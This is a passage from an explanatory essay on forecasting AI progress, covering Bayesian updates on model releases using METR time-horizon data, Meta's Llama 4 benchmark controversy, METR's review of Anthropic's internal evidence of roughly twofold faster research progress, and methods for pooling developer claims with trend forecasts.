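The weight for the four-month hypothesis is 0.30 × 0.78, or 0.23. The weights for the seven-month and 12-month hypotheses are 0.50 and 0.17. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the new probabilities, called posteriors.

| Doubling time | Predicted gain, in doublings | Prior | Posterior if the noise is 0.5 | Posterior if the noise is 0.25 |
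|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.31 | 20% | 19% | 16% |
| 7 months | 0.53 | 50% | 55% | 69% |
| 4 months | 0.93 | 30% | 26% | 15% |

From the same data, the fast hypothesis loses four percentage points if the noise is assumed to be 0.5, but half its probability if the noise is assumed to be 0.25. The formula squares the noise inside an exponent, so halving it raises every Bayes factor to the fourth power. The factor favoring seven months over four, for example, rises from 1.28 to 2.7.

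METR's error bars suggest 0.5 is about right. METR gave GPT-5 a 95% interval of 68 to 281 minutes, which spans about two doublings. A 95% interval is roughly four standard deviations wide, so the noise in that one measurement is about half a doubling. o3's result was nearly as noisy, and if the two errors were independent, the noise in the difference would be about 0.7 doublings. But they aren't fully independent, because a task suite that is too easy inflates both models' results, and this shared error reduces the noise in the difference. Models also scatter around any trend, which adds some noise back.

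The January 2026 re-measurement is a good test of the smaller noise figure. On METR's enlarged suite, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes and GPT-5 had 214, a gain of 0.82 doublings. This result would have *raised* the probability of the four-month hypothesis from 30% to 35% with noise of 0.5, or to 50% with noise of 0.25. A forecaster who assumed the smaller noise would therefore have ended up at 15% or 50%, depending on which version of the suite METR used. Errors in the analysis add to this uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

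A longer gap between models would help distinguish a seven-month doubling time from a four-month one much more than a better argument about GPT-5 would. Over 3.7 months, the two hypotheses differ by only 0.4 doublings. Assuming noise of 0.5 doublings, even a GPT-5 result exactly on the seven-month line would have favored that hypothesis by a Bayes factor of less than 1.4. A result on that line after a full year would have given a factor of 27.

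The update looks even smaller in terms of dates. Going from GPT-5's horizon to a working month (167 hours) takes a little over six doublings, which would take 74, 43 or 25 months under the three hypotheses. The average wait is 44 months under the priors, and it rises by about half a month under the first set of posteriors and about a month and a half under the second.

One release can still count heavily against an extreme hypothesis. Someone who expected GPT-5's horizon to be two doublings longer than o3's, at about six hours, was wrong by almost three standard deviations. The Bayes factor against that hypothesis, compared with a seven-month doubling time, is about 60. It should be somewhat lower in practice, because large measurement errors are more common than a normal distribution implies. Similarly, the forum user tdko (2025), in *tdko's shortform*, called GPT-5's 80% horizon strong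 evidence against the accelerating curve published with *AI 2027*. On METR's original tasks, the best 80% horizon at the end of 2025 was still about half an hour, an eighth of what the curve showed.

### How much evidence Greenblatt's revisions imply

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a careful forecaster, cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. His odds fell from 0.33 to 0.18, which implies a Bayes factor of about 0.5. He also cut his probability for 2033 from 50% to 45%, a smaller update that implies a factor of 0.8.

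In the worked example, GPT-5 alone gives a factor of 0.8 against the four-month hypothesis. Three independent results of that strength would give a combined factor of about 0.5. The comparison is loose because Greenblatt was forecasting something different, but it fits his explanation that most of his update came from the year as a whole.

Greenblatt's reasoning about 2033 also matches the table, where the slow hypothesis loses probability along with the fast one. He took steady progress in 2025 as evidence that AI hadn't reached the top of an S-curve soon after GPT-4. He thought this was a reasonable case for *raising* his 2033 estimate, though other evidence outweighed it. A release that is on trend should make a forecaster more confident in the trend, which narrows the range from both ends.

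In his second revision, in February 2026, he raised his estimate from about 15% to just under 30%, which multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Under his older, stricter definition of full automation, the new estimate was 26%, which multiplied the odds by 2.0.

Neither factor measures the effect of a single model on the forecast. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research lists other reasons for the second one, including an expected jump in training compute during 2026 and signs that better software around the models would get much more out of them. He also wrote that just thinking about his estimates had shifted them moderately within one week, so anyone who borrows these factors should treat them as "about half" and "about double".

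### Llama 4 was Meta's problem

A weak release can change what people believe about the developer's honesty or judgement, its position against its rivals, and how fast AI as a whole is improving. It often changes some of these beliefs but not others, as happened with Meta in 2025.

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout, on 5 April 2025. In its launch statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta said that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o across a broad range of tests and that an experimental chat version scored 1417 on LMArena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model still in training, which it said already outperformed GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests.

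Three days later, LMArena responded to complaints in a statement reposted by Willison (2025), saying Meta "should have made it clearer" that the highly ranked entry was a version customised to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head votes, added the version that people could download, and changed its rules. Meta had partly disclosed the difference by using the word "experimental", but few readers would have guessed what the word meant.

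Behemoth fared worse. In May, Crouse (2025) reported in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* that Meta had postponed it from April to an unspecified date in the autumn, and that critics inside and outside the company were asking whether large models had reached a plateau. In *Muse Spark* (2026), Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, describes Muse Spark as Meta's first new release since Llama 4 a year earlier. So outsiders never got to check Meta's claims about Behemoth.

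The critics who spoke of a plateau were mistaken, and the evidence was available at the time. OpenAI released o3 eleven days after Llama 4, and METR measured o3's time horizon at 92 minutes, compared with 56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February. Llama 4 was good evidence that Meta had fallen behind and that its benchmark claims needed checking, but it was almost no evidence about the pace of the field.

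Meta's later models show that a developer can regain a lost position quickly, though perhaps not permanently. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 52 points on its Intelligence Index in April 2026, behind only three rival models. Maverick had scored 18, partly because, unlike Muse Spark, it didn't reason before answering. Meta had also given Artificial Analysis early access, a sensible way to rebuild trust after the LMArena affair.

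In July, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gave the next version 51 points, eight more than the 43 it listed for the original Muse Spark. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 60. The original's earlier headline score was slightly above 51, so the index had evidently changed. A reader who compared the two headline scores without checking the scale would have mistaken the gain for a small decline, and so for a second disappointment from Meta.

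In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced two more models with "state-of-the-art performance" on personal and professional agent tasks. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, called them an important test of Meta's investments in AI. Artificial Analysis had found Muse Spark unremarkable at agent work in April and its successor still behind the leaders in July, so this claim especially needed an outside check. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. The gap had grown from nine points in July to 21, although the score excludes the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, and covers much more than agent tasks. Meta seems to have lost ground again as other developers kept improving.

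### Questions to ask after a release

A weak release should move a forecast less if the developer has a better model it hasn't released. OpenAI built GPT-5 to be cheap to run and was holding back a model that was better at mathematics, so GPT-5 was a poor measure of the company's limits. But Meta's unreleased Behemoth shows why forecasters shouldn't accept this excuse too easily. A better model should count for less each month it stays unreleased, and it helps to ask the developer for a release date.

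The less time has passed since the last release, the less improvement anyone should expect. On a seven-month trend, a model that comes two months after its predecessor should gain less than 0.3 doublings. With noise of 0.5 doublings, it would measure worse than its predecessor about 28% of the time even if it were exactly on trend. After a year, this would almost never happen. As developers release models more often, they will produce more of these false disappointments. In November 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis described Google's Gemini 4 Neon as a small gain in intelligence over Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17% lower cost, and noted that Google was speeding up its releases, which should make the gain from each one smaller.

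Checking whether independent tests agree also helps. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique of METR's measure, argues that time horizons reveal the trend over several years but not over a few months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously much better than GPT-4, which came out 15 months earlier, but METR's intervals for the two overlap substantially. Averaging four equally noisy tests with independent errors would cut the noise from 0.5 doublings to 0.25, which would justify the larger update in the table. Four real tests would reduce the noise less, because so many tests consist of programming problems that they share many of their errors.

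Rivals' results probably matter most for the pace of the field. Imagine that a flagship disappoints 20% of the time in normal conditions and 60% of the time in a general slowdown. Someone who looks at one weak flagship gets a Bayes factor of 3 in favor of a slowdown. If two rivals released good models in the same months, the factor becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8} = 0.75,$$

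which is slight evidence *against* a slowdown. Three weak flagships would give a factor of 27. That overstates the case somewhat, because developers buy similar chips and copy each other's methods, and a temporary shortage could hold all of them back at once.

Finally, the size of the update depends on the result expected under each hypothesis, and after a launch those expectations are easy to adjust to fit the result unless someone wrote them down beforehand. Cotra could check her forecasts for 2026 within weeks because she had published numbers in January. A useful record would include the expected results, the assumed noise, and which test will count. Most people who called GPT-5 a failure had recorded none of these, so nobody can work out how much they should have updated.

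### Waiting, and overreacting to a strong release

Most of these questions take a few weeks to answer. METR published its GPT-5 result in launch week, but took about three and a half weeks for Claude Opus 4.5 and a month for Claude Mythos Preview. Greenblatt had planned to reassess two to six weeks after GPT-5's launch, which seems about right. Hardly any decision that depends on a 2029 forecast has to be made in those weeks, and launch-day opinions can reflect a fault in the product, as they did with GPT-5. But another model will always be about to come out, so a forecaster who waits for the next result may never update. Reviewing the forecast on a fixed quarterly schedule avoids this.

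The same caution applies to strong releases. Opus 4.5 came out 7.3 months after o3, and METR first estimated its horizon at 289 minutes, a gain of 1.65 doublings. If a forecaster started again from the priors in the table and used noise of 0.5, this gain would raise the probability of the four-month hypothesis from 30% to 52%. But METR's interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which implies noise of about 0.9, and with that noise the probability rises only to 37%. A forecaster who kept using the noise from GPT-5 would have overreacted, because METR had too few long tasks to measure the better model as precisely.

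Mythos Preview was harder still to interpret. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, up from about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 two months earlier, which works out to a doubling every six weeks. Its 50% horizon rose from 12 hours to at least 16, which works out to a doubling about every five months if the true figure was 16. People could therefore justify either excitement or disappointment about the release, depending on which horizon they quoted.

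When several good models are measured with noise, the one that scores highest is also more likely than the others to have an error in its favor. If models' true performance varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best estimate for a model measured one doubling above trend is about 0.4 above, since $0.4^2/(0.4^2+0.5^2) \approx 0.4$. Likewise, the best estimate for a model measured one doubling below trend is about 0.4 below.

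### When a large update is right

The strongest argument for a big change of mind in August 2025 was that developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, yet none of this had produced a very large jump. Greenblatt himself made this argument, which didn't depend on GPT-5's score.

Several weak releases in a row should move a forecast much more than one. Suppose a believer in very fast progress gives each much larger training run a 50% chance of producing a big jump, while a sceptic gives it 10%. One run without a jump has a Bayes factor of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, which is weak evidence against the believer's view. Four in a row have a combined factor of about 0.1, which would lower a 25% credence in that view to 3%.

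A capability trend that depends on growing budgets will slow when the budgets stop growing, even if every release so far has been on time. If rising spending accounts for two thirds of the progress behind a seven-month doubling time, then flat spending would lengthen the doubling time to 21 months. On this view, a model that matches the trend but cost far more than expected is a reason to forecast slower progress.

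Going all the way to 3% would have been a mistake because the runs weren't independent. Developers were learning to use the same new methods on the same generation of chips, so one shared difficulty could have spoiled several runs. The following winter's models did much better, which weakened the case considerably. It is now strongest for work that a computer can't check. The one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration offers only weak support, because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

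A long period without a new record would be much stronger evidence of a slower pace than any single weak release. If no developer beat the record for six months, it would have missed an expected rise of 1.5 doublings under the four-month hypothesis, but only half a doubling under the 12-month one. With noise of 0.5 doublings, the Bayes factor in favor of the slower pace would be about 55. With the noise of 0.9 doublings implied by METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5, it would be only 3.4, so the forecaster would also need harder tests.

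## What did outsiders find when they checked a developer's internal data?

Outsiders who measure only released models may need a year to tell a change in the pace of progress from noise. A developer's staff can tell sooner because they also have results for unreleased models. In August 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to some of this internal data. METR concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of help from AI. Within a week, some of the best-known forecasters had moved their forecasts at least a year earlier.

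### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's own list of the data, which also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, so it relied largely on the company's own records.

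Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised Anthropic's redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

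Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors might well like to hear that its research had doubled in speed. But Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they convinced themselves of it without good evidence.

### About twice the earlier pace

METR's main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

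| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in nearly two. The 95% interval accounts only for statistical noise in the main analysis. Changing the analysis widens the range considerably, and a pace of 1.1 would mean that progress had barely sped up.

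METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the 1.9 could still be right. The benchmarks also cover mostly well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are nearing the top scores on many of them.

METR then guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, "perhaps" 80%. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI by itself has raised the pace to about 1.7 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI was now the main thing sustaining it.

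The gain came from people who worked much faster with AI than without it, not from Claude running Anthropic's research. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life".

### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

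According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can partly examine the 1.9 figure, because METR described the index and showed how the result varied. But the reasons for the 80% figure are redacted, so readers can't examine it. Nor can they examine the reasons for METR's finding, reported by Lorica, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

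METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

The 80% figure is therefore an informed guess by people with unusually good access. It is better evidence than the developer's word, because METR had much less reason to exaggerate and could have published a conclusion the developer didn't like, but it is weaker than a result that a critic could recalculate.

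### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same risk report, which put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

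The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but readers couldn't tell whether it meant 1.2 or 1.97, and Anthropic couldn't measure its own progress nearly well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

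In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had found a related fault. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence for this was inadequate. Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. Anthropic seems to have erred on the reassuring side both times. People who worry only about hype would have adjusted its August statement in the wrong direction.

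Anthropic's position changed quickly in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through the documents for the company's share sale. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, it announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it had said that this model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, since the card assesses one model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go.

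A company can be penalized for a false statement in a securities filing, so the amendment is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders sincerely expect progress at twice the old pace. It adds little to the evidence that progress is already that fast. A company can also get into trouble for leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus, so its lawyers have a reason to include a warning even when they aren't sure it is needed.

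Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thought the threshold had already been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises the policy as requiring that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that automation be a plausible cause. METR's estimate of roughly a twofold overall speedup meets the numerical requirement. Someone who counted only the speedup due to AI would get a factor of 1.7 and could disagree that the threshold had been crossed.

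### Why forecasters moved their dates

The AI Futures Project had published new forecasts in August. Even its most aggressive model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They define this as, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Eli Lifland's median forecast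 for the Automated Coder, a much easier milestone, was January 2030.

They reached their new dates with several simple methods and one complicated one.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's own estimates of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
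| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much extra uplift each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can drive runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the project's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

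A rough calculation gives an answer similar to the third method's. Claude's share of Anthropic's model development rose from almost nothing to 26% between February and August, and at that rate it would reach 100% around January 2028. That date may be too early, because the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest, or too late, because AI may speed up its own progress. The second and fourth methods also depend on Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity, and people have been poor judges of that.

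The six dates mostly rely on Anthropic's data from a single year, so they are weaker evidence than six independent estimates would be. If Anthropic's recent progress was a temporary burst, or if its index overstates the change, most of the dates are too early.

The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. To get it, the forecasters discarded all of their model's simulated futures that didn't have a large enough speed-up by now. Even with the most aggressive settings, fewer than one in 25 were left. These runs have the most extreme assumptions about automation, so they naturally show rapid progress afterwards. When the forecasters also required AI to have sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later. They looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. A model that gave so little probability to the present isn't a very good guide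 to next year, even after filtering.

Not everyone changed their forecast that much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people are overreacting. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Cotra's calculation

Like Greenblatt's formula for the Mythos survey, Cotra's argument starts from the fact that research staff control only part of AI progress. Suppose better methods normally supply two thirds of progress and growth in computing power supplies the rest. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must then improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total:

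$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} = 2$$

Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace takes more help each month. Cotra's final guess is an uplift of about ten, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day.

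Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12-fold, close to Cotra's guess. But the earlier fourfold figure for Mythos came from a survey that Redwood Research had good reason to question, and people may be no better at judging a 12-fold uplift than a fourfold one. Under Greenblatt's formula from that dispute, a true 12-fold acceleration of all labour would make progress almost three times as fast, whereas METR found that it was about twice as fast. Staff may be overestimating their uplift, or the easy ideas may be running out, as Cotra supposes. Either way, the roughly fortyfold uplift that Anthropic claimed in the spring would be needed to double the pace now looks much too high.

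Cotra's most dramatic conclusion is that if the acceleration compounds, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose progress now runs at twice the old pace, and the pace doubles again after every "old year" of progress (the amount that used to take a year). The next old year takes six months, the one after it three months, then six weeks, and the whole infinite series adds up to 12 months. If each doubling takes two old years, the total is 24 months. If the pace stays at twice the old one, ten old years of progress take five years.

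METR's estimate supports the starting pace in this calculation. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly the pace will rise again, which is the main thing anyone needs to know to choose between one year and five. Finding that out would take several measurements over time.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

METR's findings are a reason to doubt the earliest dates. An assistant that can't make the most important contributions to model training on its own can still write code, run experiments and find bugs, which may be most of a researcher's week. AI can therefore speed up research a great deal while still being far from replacing researchers. To meet the February 2027 date, AI would have to go from "signs of life" to being worth more than a team of the best human researchers in about four months.

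Another objection is that Anthropic may only have been catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of posts on LessWrong, makes this argument in a post added after METR's report. On the public capabilities index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models went through a similar change only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic's acceleration may have had the same cause as OpenAI's and arrived a year later.

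This explanation fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, and it explains why the industry isn't moving at four times its old pace after two doublings. It explains less clearly why Anthropic would have had to wait until late 2025, since the company had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that February. METR's finding about training compute also counts somewhat against the explanation, if large-scale reinforcement learning would have needed a jump in computing power. The redacted figures on reinforcement learning could probably help settle the question.

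If nostalgebraist is right, forecasters should still expect Anthropic to keep its new pace, but they have much less reason to expect that pace to rise again. Industry-wide forecasts would also change little, because forecasters who had followed the leading models since 2024 were already using the faster trend. Over the next year, scores should rise along a new straight line if the change was a one-off, or keep curving upward if growing automation is the cause.

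Revenue can be misread in a similar way. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, which could have raised the combined growth rate even if neither company's growth had sped up.

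### What forecasts from public releases missed

Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see just one change of pace, a jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The acceleration became clear once METR's chart included recent internal models.

A delay between building and releasing models can hide a change in the pace of progress, even when the released models are as good as the internal ones. Suppose a company's best model gains 15 points a year on some index, and in January the pace doubles to 30. By July, the best internal model is 7.5 points above its old trend. If the company releases each model three months after finishing it, the best public model is only 3.75 points above the old trend for public models. That is about three months of progress at the old pace, and a forecaster could easily dismiss it as one good release.

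But forecasters had more evidence than the released models. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model. Both estimates were already well above what Greenblatt had expected. Mowshowitz asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their internal pace.

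Doubters had good reason to be skeptical. Anthropic's productivity survey in the spring had been poor, its August report had used vaguer language than its private estimates justified, and outsiders couldn't tell which of its figures to trust. METR's visit moved the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, but it mattered because people who had discounted Anthropic's number now heard nearly the same number from METR. Those who had ignored the system cards entirely therefore had to revise their views the most in November.

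Analysts can also exaggerate an acceleration if they carelessly mix internal data with public data. For example, a chart might date older models by their release and the newest by when staff first used them, six weeks before release. A year's progress would then seem to take ten and a half months, about 14% faster than it was. More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI guards against this in its work on public models by drawing a line from each record to the next, so that several small steps don't look faster than one large one. It also repeats the analysis with only the main numbered releases. An outside team that checks another developer should ask for both a first-use date and a release date for every model.

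## How can claims and trends be combined into one forecast?

Most forecasters will never see a developer's internal data. They have a date the company has announced and a trend line that implies a later one, and they have to decide how much weight to give each.

### Four ways to use a developer's date

The simplest choice is to ignore the developer's date and forecast from the trend alone. This makes sense if the milestone is too vague to test, but it leaves out whatever the developer knows about models still in training. A forecaster can instead multiply the wait the developer promised by a delay factor. The forecaster can also combine the adjusted date with the trend forecast, giving each some weight. Or the forecaster can set the date aside and put the developer's measurements, such as its revenue or its staff's productivity, into a model of AI progress.

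The last option is the best in theory. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) explain in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that the ideal is to combine the information behind the forecasts, not the forecasts themselves. They also quote an older list of reasons why this is almost never possible, including "company confidentiality". So for most timeline claims, pooling the forecasts is the best an outsider can do.

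### A six-month promise and a 20-month trend

If a developer promises a milestone in six months, it should arrive in six to 18 months by Benjamin Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders' promises, which amounts to a delay factor between one and three. The natural midpoint is the geometric mean, $\sqrt{6 \times 18} \approx 10.4$ months, because the range comes from multipliers. We assume a 10% chance that the milestone arrives before this range and a 10% chance that it arrives after.

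Suppose also that the trend gives 20 months and is uncertain by the same factor in each direction, so its range runs from 11.5 to 35 months. If the two forecasts have equal weight and equal spread on a logarithmic scale, the pooled median is

$$\sqrt{10.4 \times 20} \approx 14.4 \text{ months.}$$

The range around that median depends on how the forecaster pools. Let $F_1(t)$ be the probability that the milestone arrives within $t$ months according to the discounted claim, and $F_2(t)$ the same for the trend. Averaging the probabilities, which statisticians call linear pooling, gives

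$$F(t) = w\,F_1(t) + (1-w)\,F_2(t),$$

where $w$ is the weight on the claim. Averaging the logarithms, or logarithmic pooling, works on the densities $f_1$ and $f_2$, which describe how likely each arrival date is:

$$f(t) \propto f_1(t)^{w}\, f_2(t)^{1-w}.$$

The table gives the results for $w = 0.5$, assuming that both forecasts are bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Chance within six months | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
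|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted claim | 10% | 6 months | 10.4 months | 18 months |
| Trend | 0.2% | 11.5 months | 20 months | 35 months |
| Average of the probabilities | 5% | 7.2 months | 14.4 months | 29 months |
| Average of the logarithms | 2% | 8.3 months | 14.4 months | 25 months |

Both methods give the same median, but averaging the probabilities gives a wider range, because a date stays fairly likely if either forecast makes it likely. Averaging the logarithms favors dates that are plausible under both forecasts. The difference matters most to someone who has to prepare for an early arrival, because the chance that the developer is on time is two and a half times as high when the probabilities are averaged.

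### Which average to use

A forecaster who thinks only one of two sources is right, but can't tell which, should average their probabilities. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put the chance of an event at 10% and 1%. If each expert is equally likely to be the one worth trusting, the chance is 5.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives only 3.2%.

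Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities (logarithmic pooling) is better if both sources are competent and each has seen part of the evidence. A very low probability then suggests that its source has useful evidence, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that logarithmic pooling gives such probabilities substantial weight, while a plain average (linear pooling) largely hides them. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' evidence, and cites studies in which it performed very well on real data. In an example from that paper, logarithmic pooling of 0.1% and 50% gives about 3%, whereas the plain average is 25%.

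That example also shows the danger that one overconfident source can almost rule out an outcome. Logarithmic pooling also gives more weight to a source with a narrow range, whether or not that precision is justified. If the developer in the example gave a range half as wide on the logarithmic scale, with the same midpoint, the pooled median would fall from 14.4 months to 11.8. Averaging the probabilities would move it only to 12.9.

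For AI dates, averaging the probabilities (linear pooling) is probably the safer default. Gneiting and Ranjan show that it tends to widen the spread, which hurts if the sources are well calibrated but helps if they are overconfident. Recent AI forecasts have looked overconfident in both directions. Amodei's 90% prediction came true about a year late for merged code, and the AI Futures Project's August model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's findings implied in November. However, the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that the pooled forecast can become underconfident when the sources disagree strongly, and that it can have more than one peak. In the example, two peaks would appear on the logarithmic scale if the trend gave a date more than about 24 months away. A median between two peaks may be a date that is unlikely under both forecasts.

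*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that averaging the dates (which gives 15.2 months here) and the ends of the ranges, as many people would, always produces a narrower forecast than averaging the probabilities. The narrowness is often unjustified. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) tested the method on 49 studies of expert judgement and rejected the hypothesis that it was statistically accurate in 28 of them.

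### Counting the same evidence twice

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark explained that he was looking at "a technological trend". He may also have used private data. But if he relied mostly on public charts, a forecaster who combines his claim with a trend forecast is largely counting the same evidence twice.

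Counting the same evidence twice is a worse error for someone who updates on each source in turn. Suppose the public trend has already doubled a forecaster's odds of some milestone by 2028, raising its chance from 20% to 33%. If a developer then announces that the milestone is coming, based entirely on the same trend, the forecaster has learned nothing new. Doubling the odds again would wrongly raise the chance to 50%.

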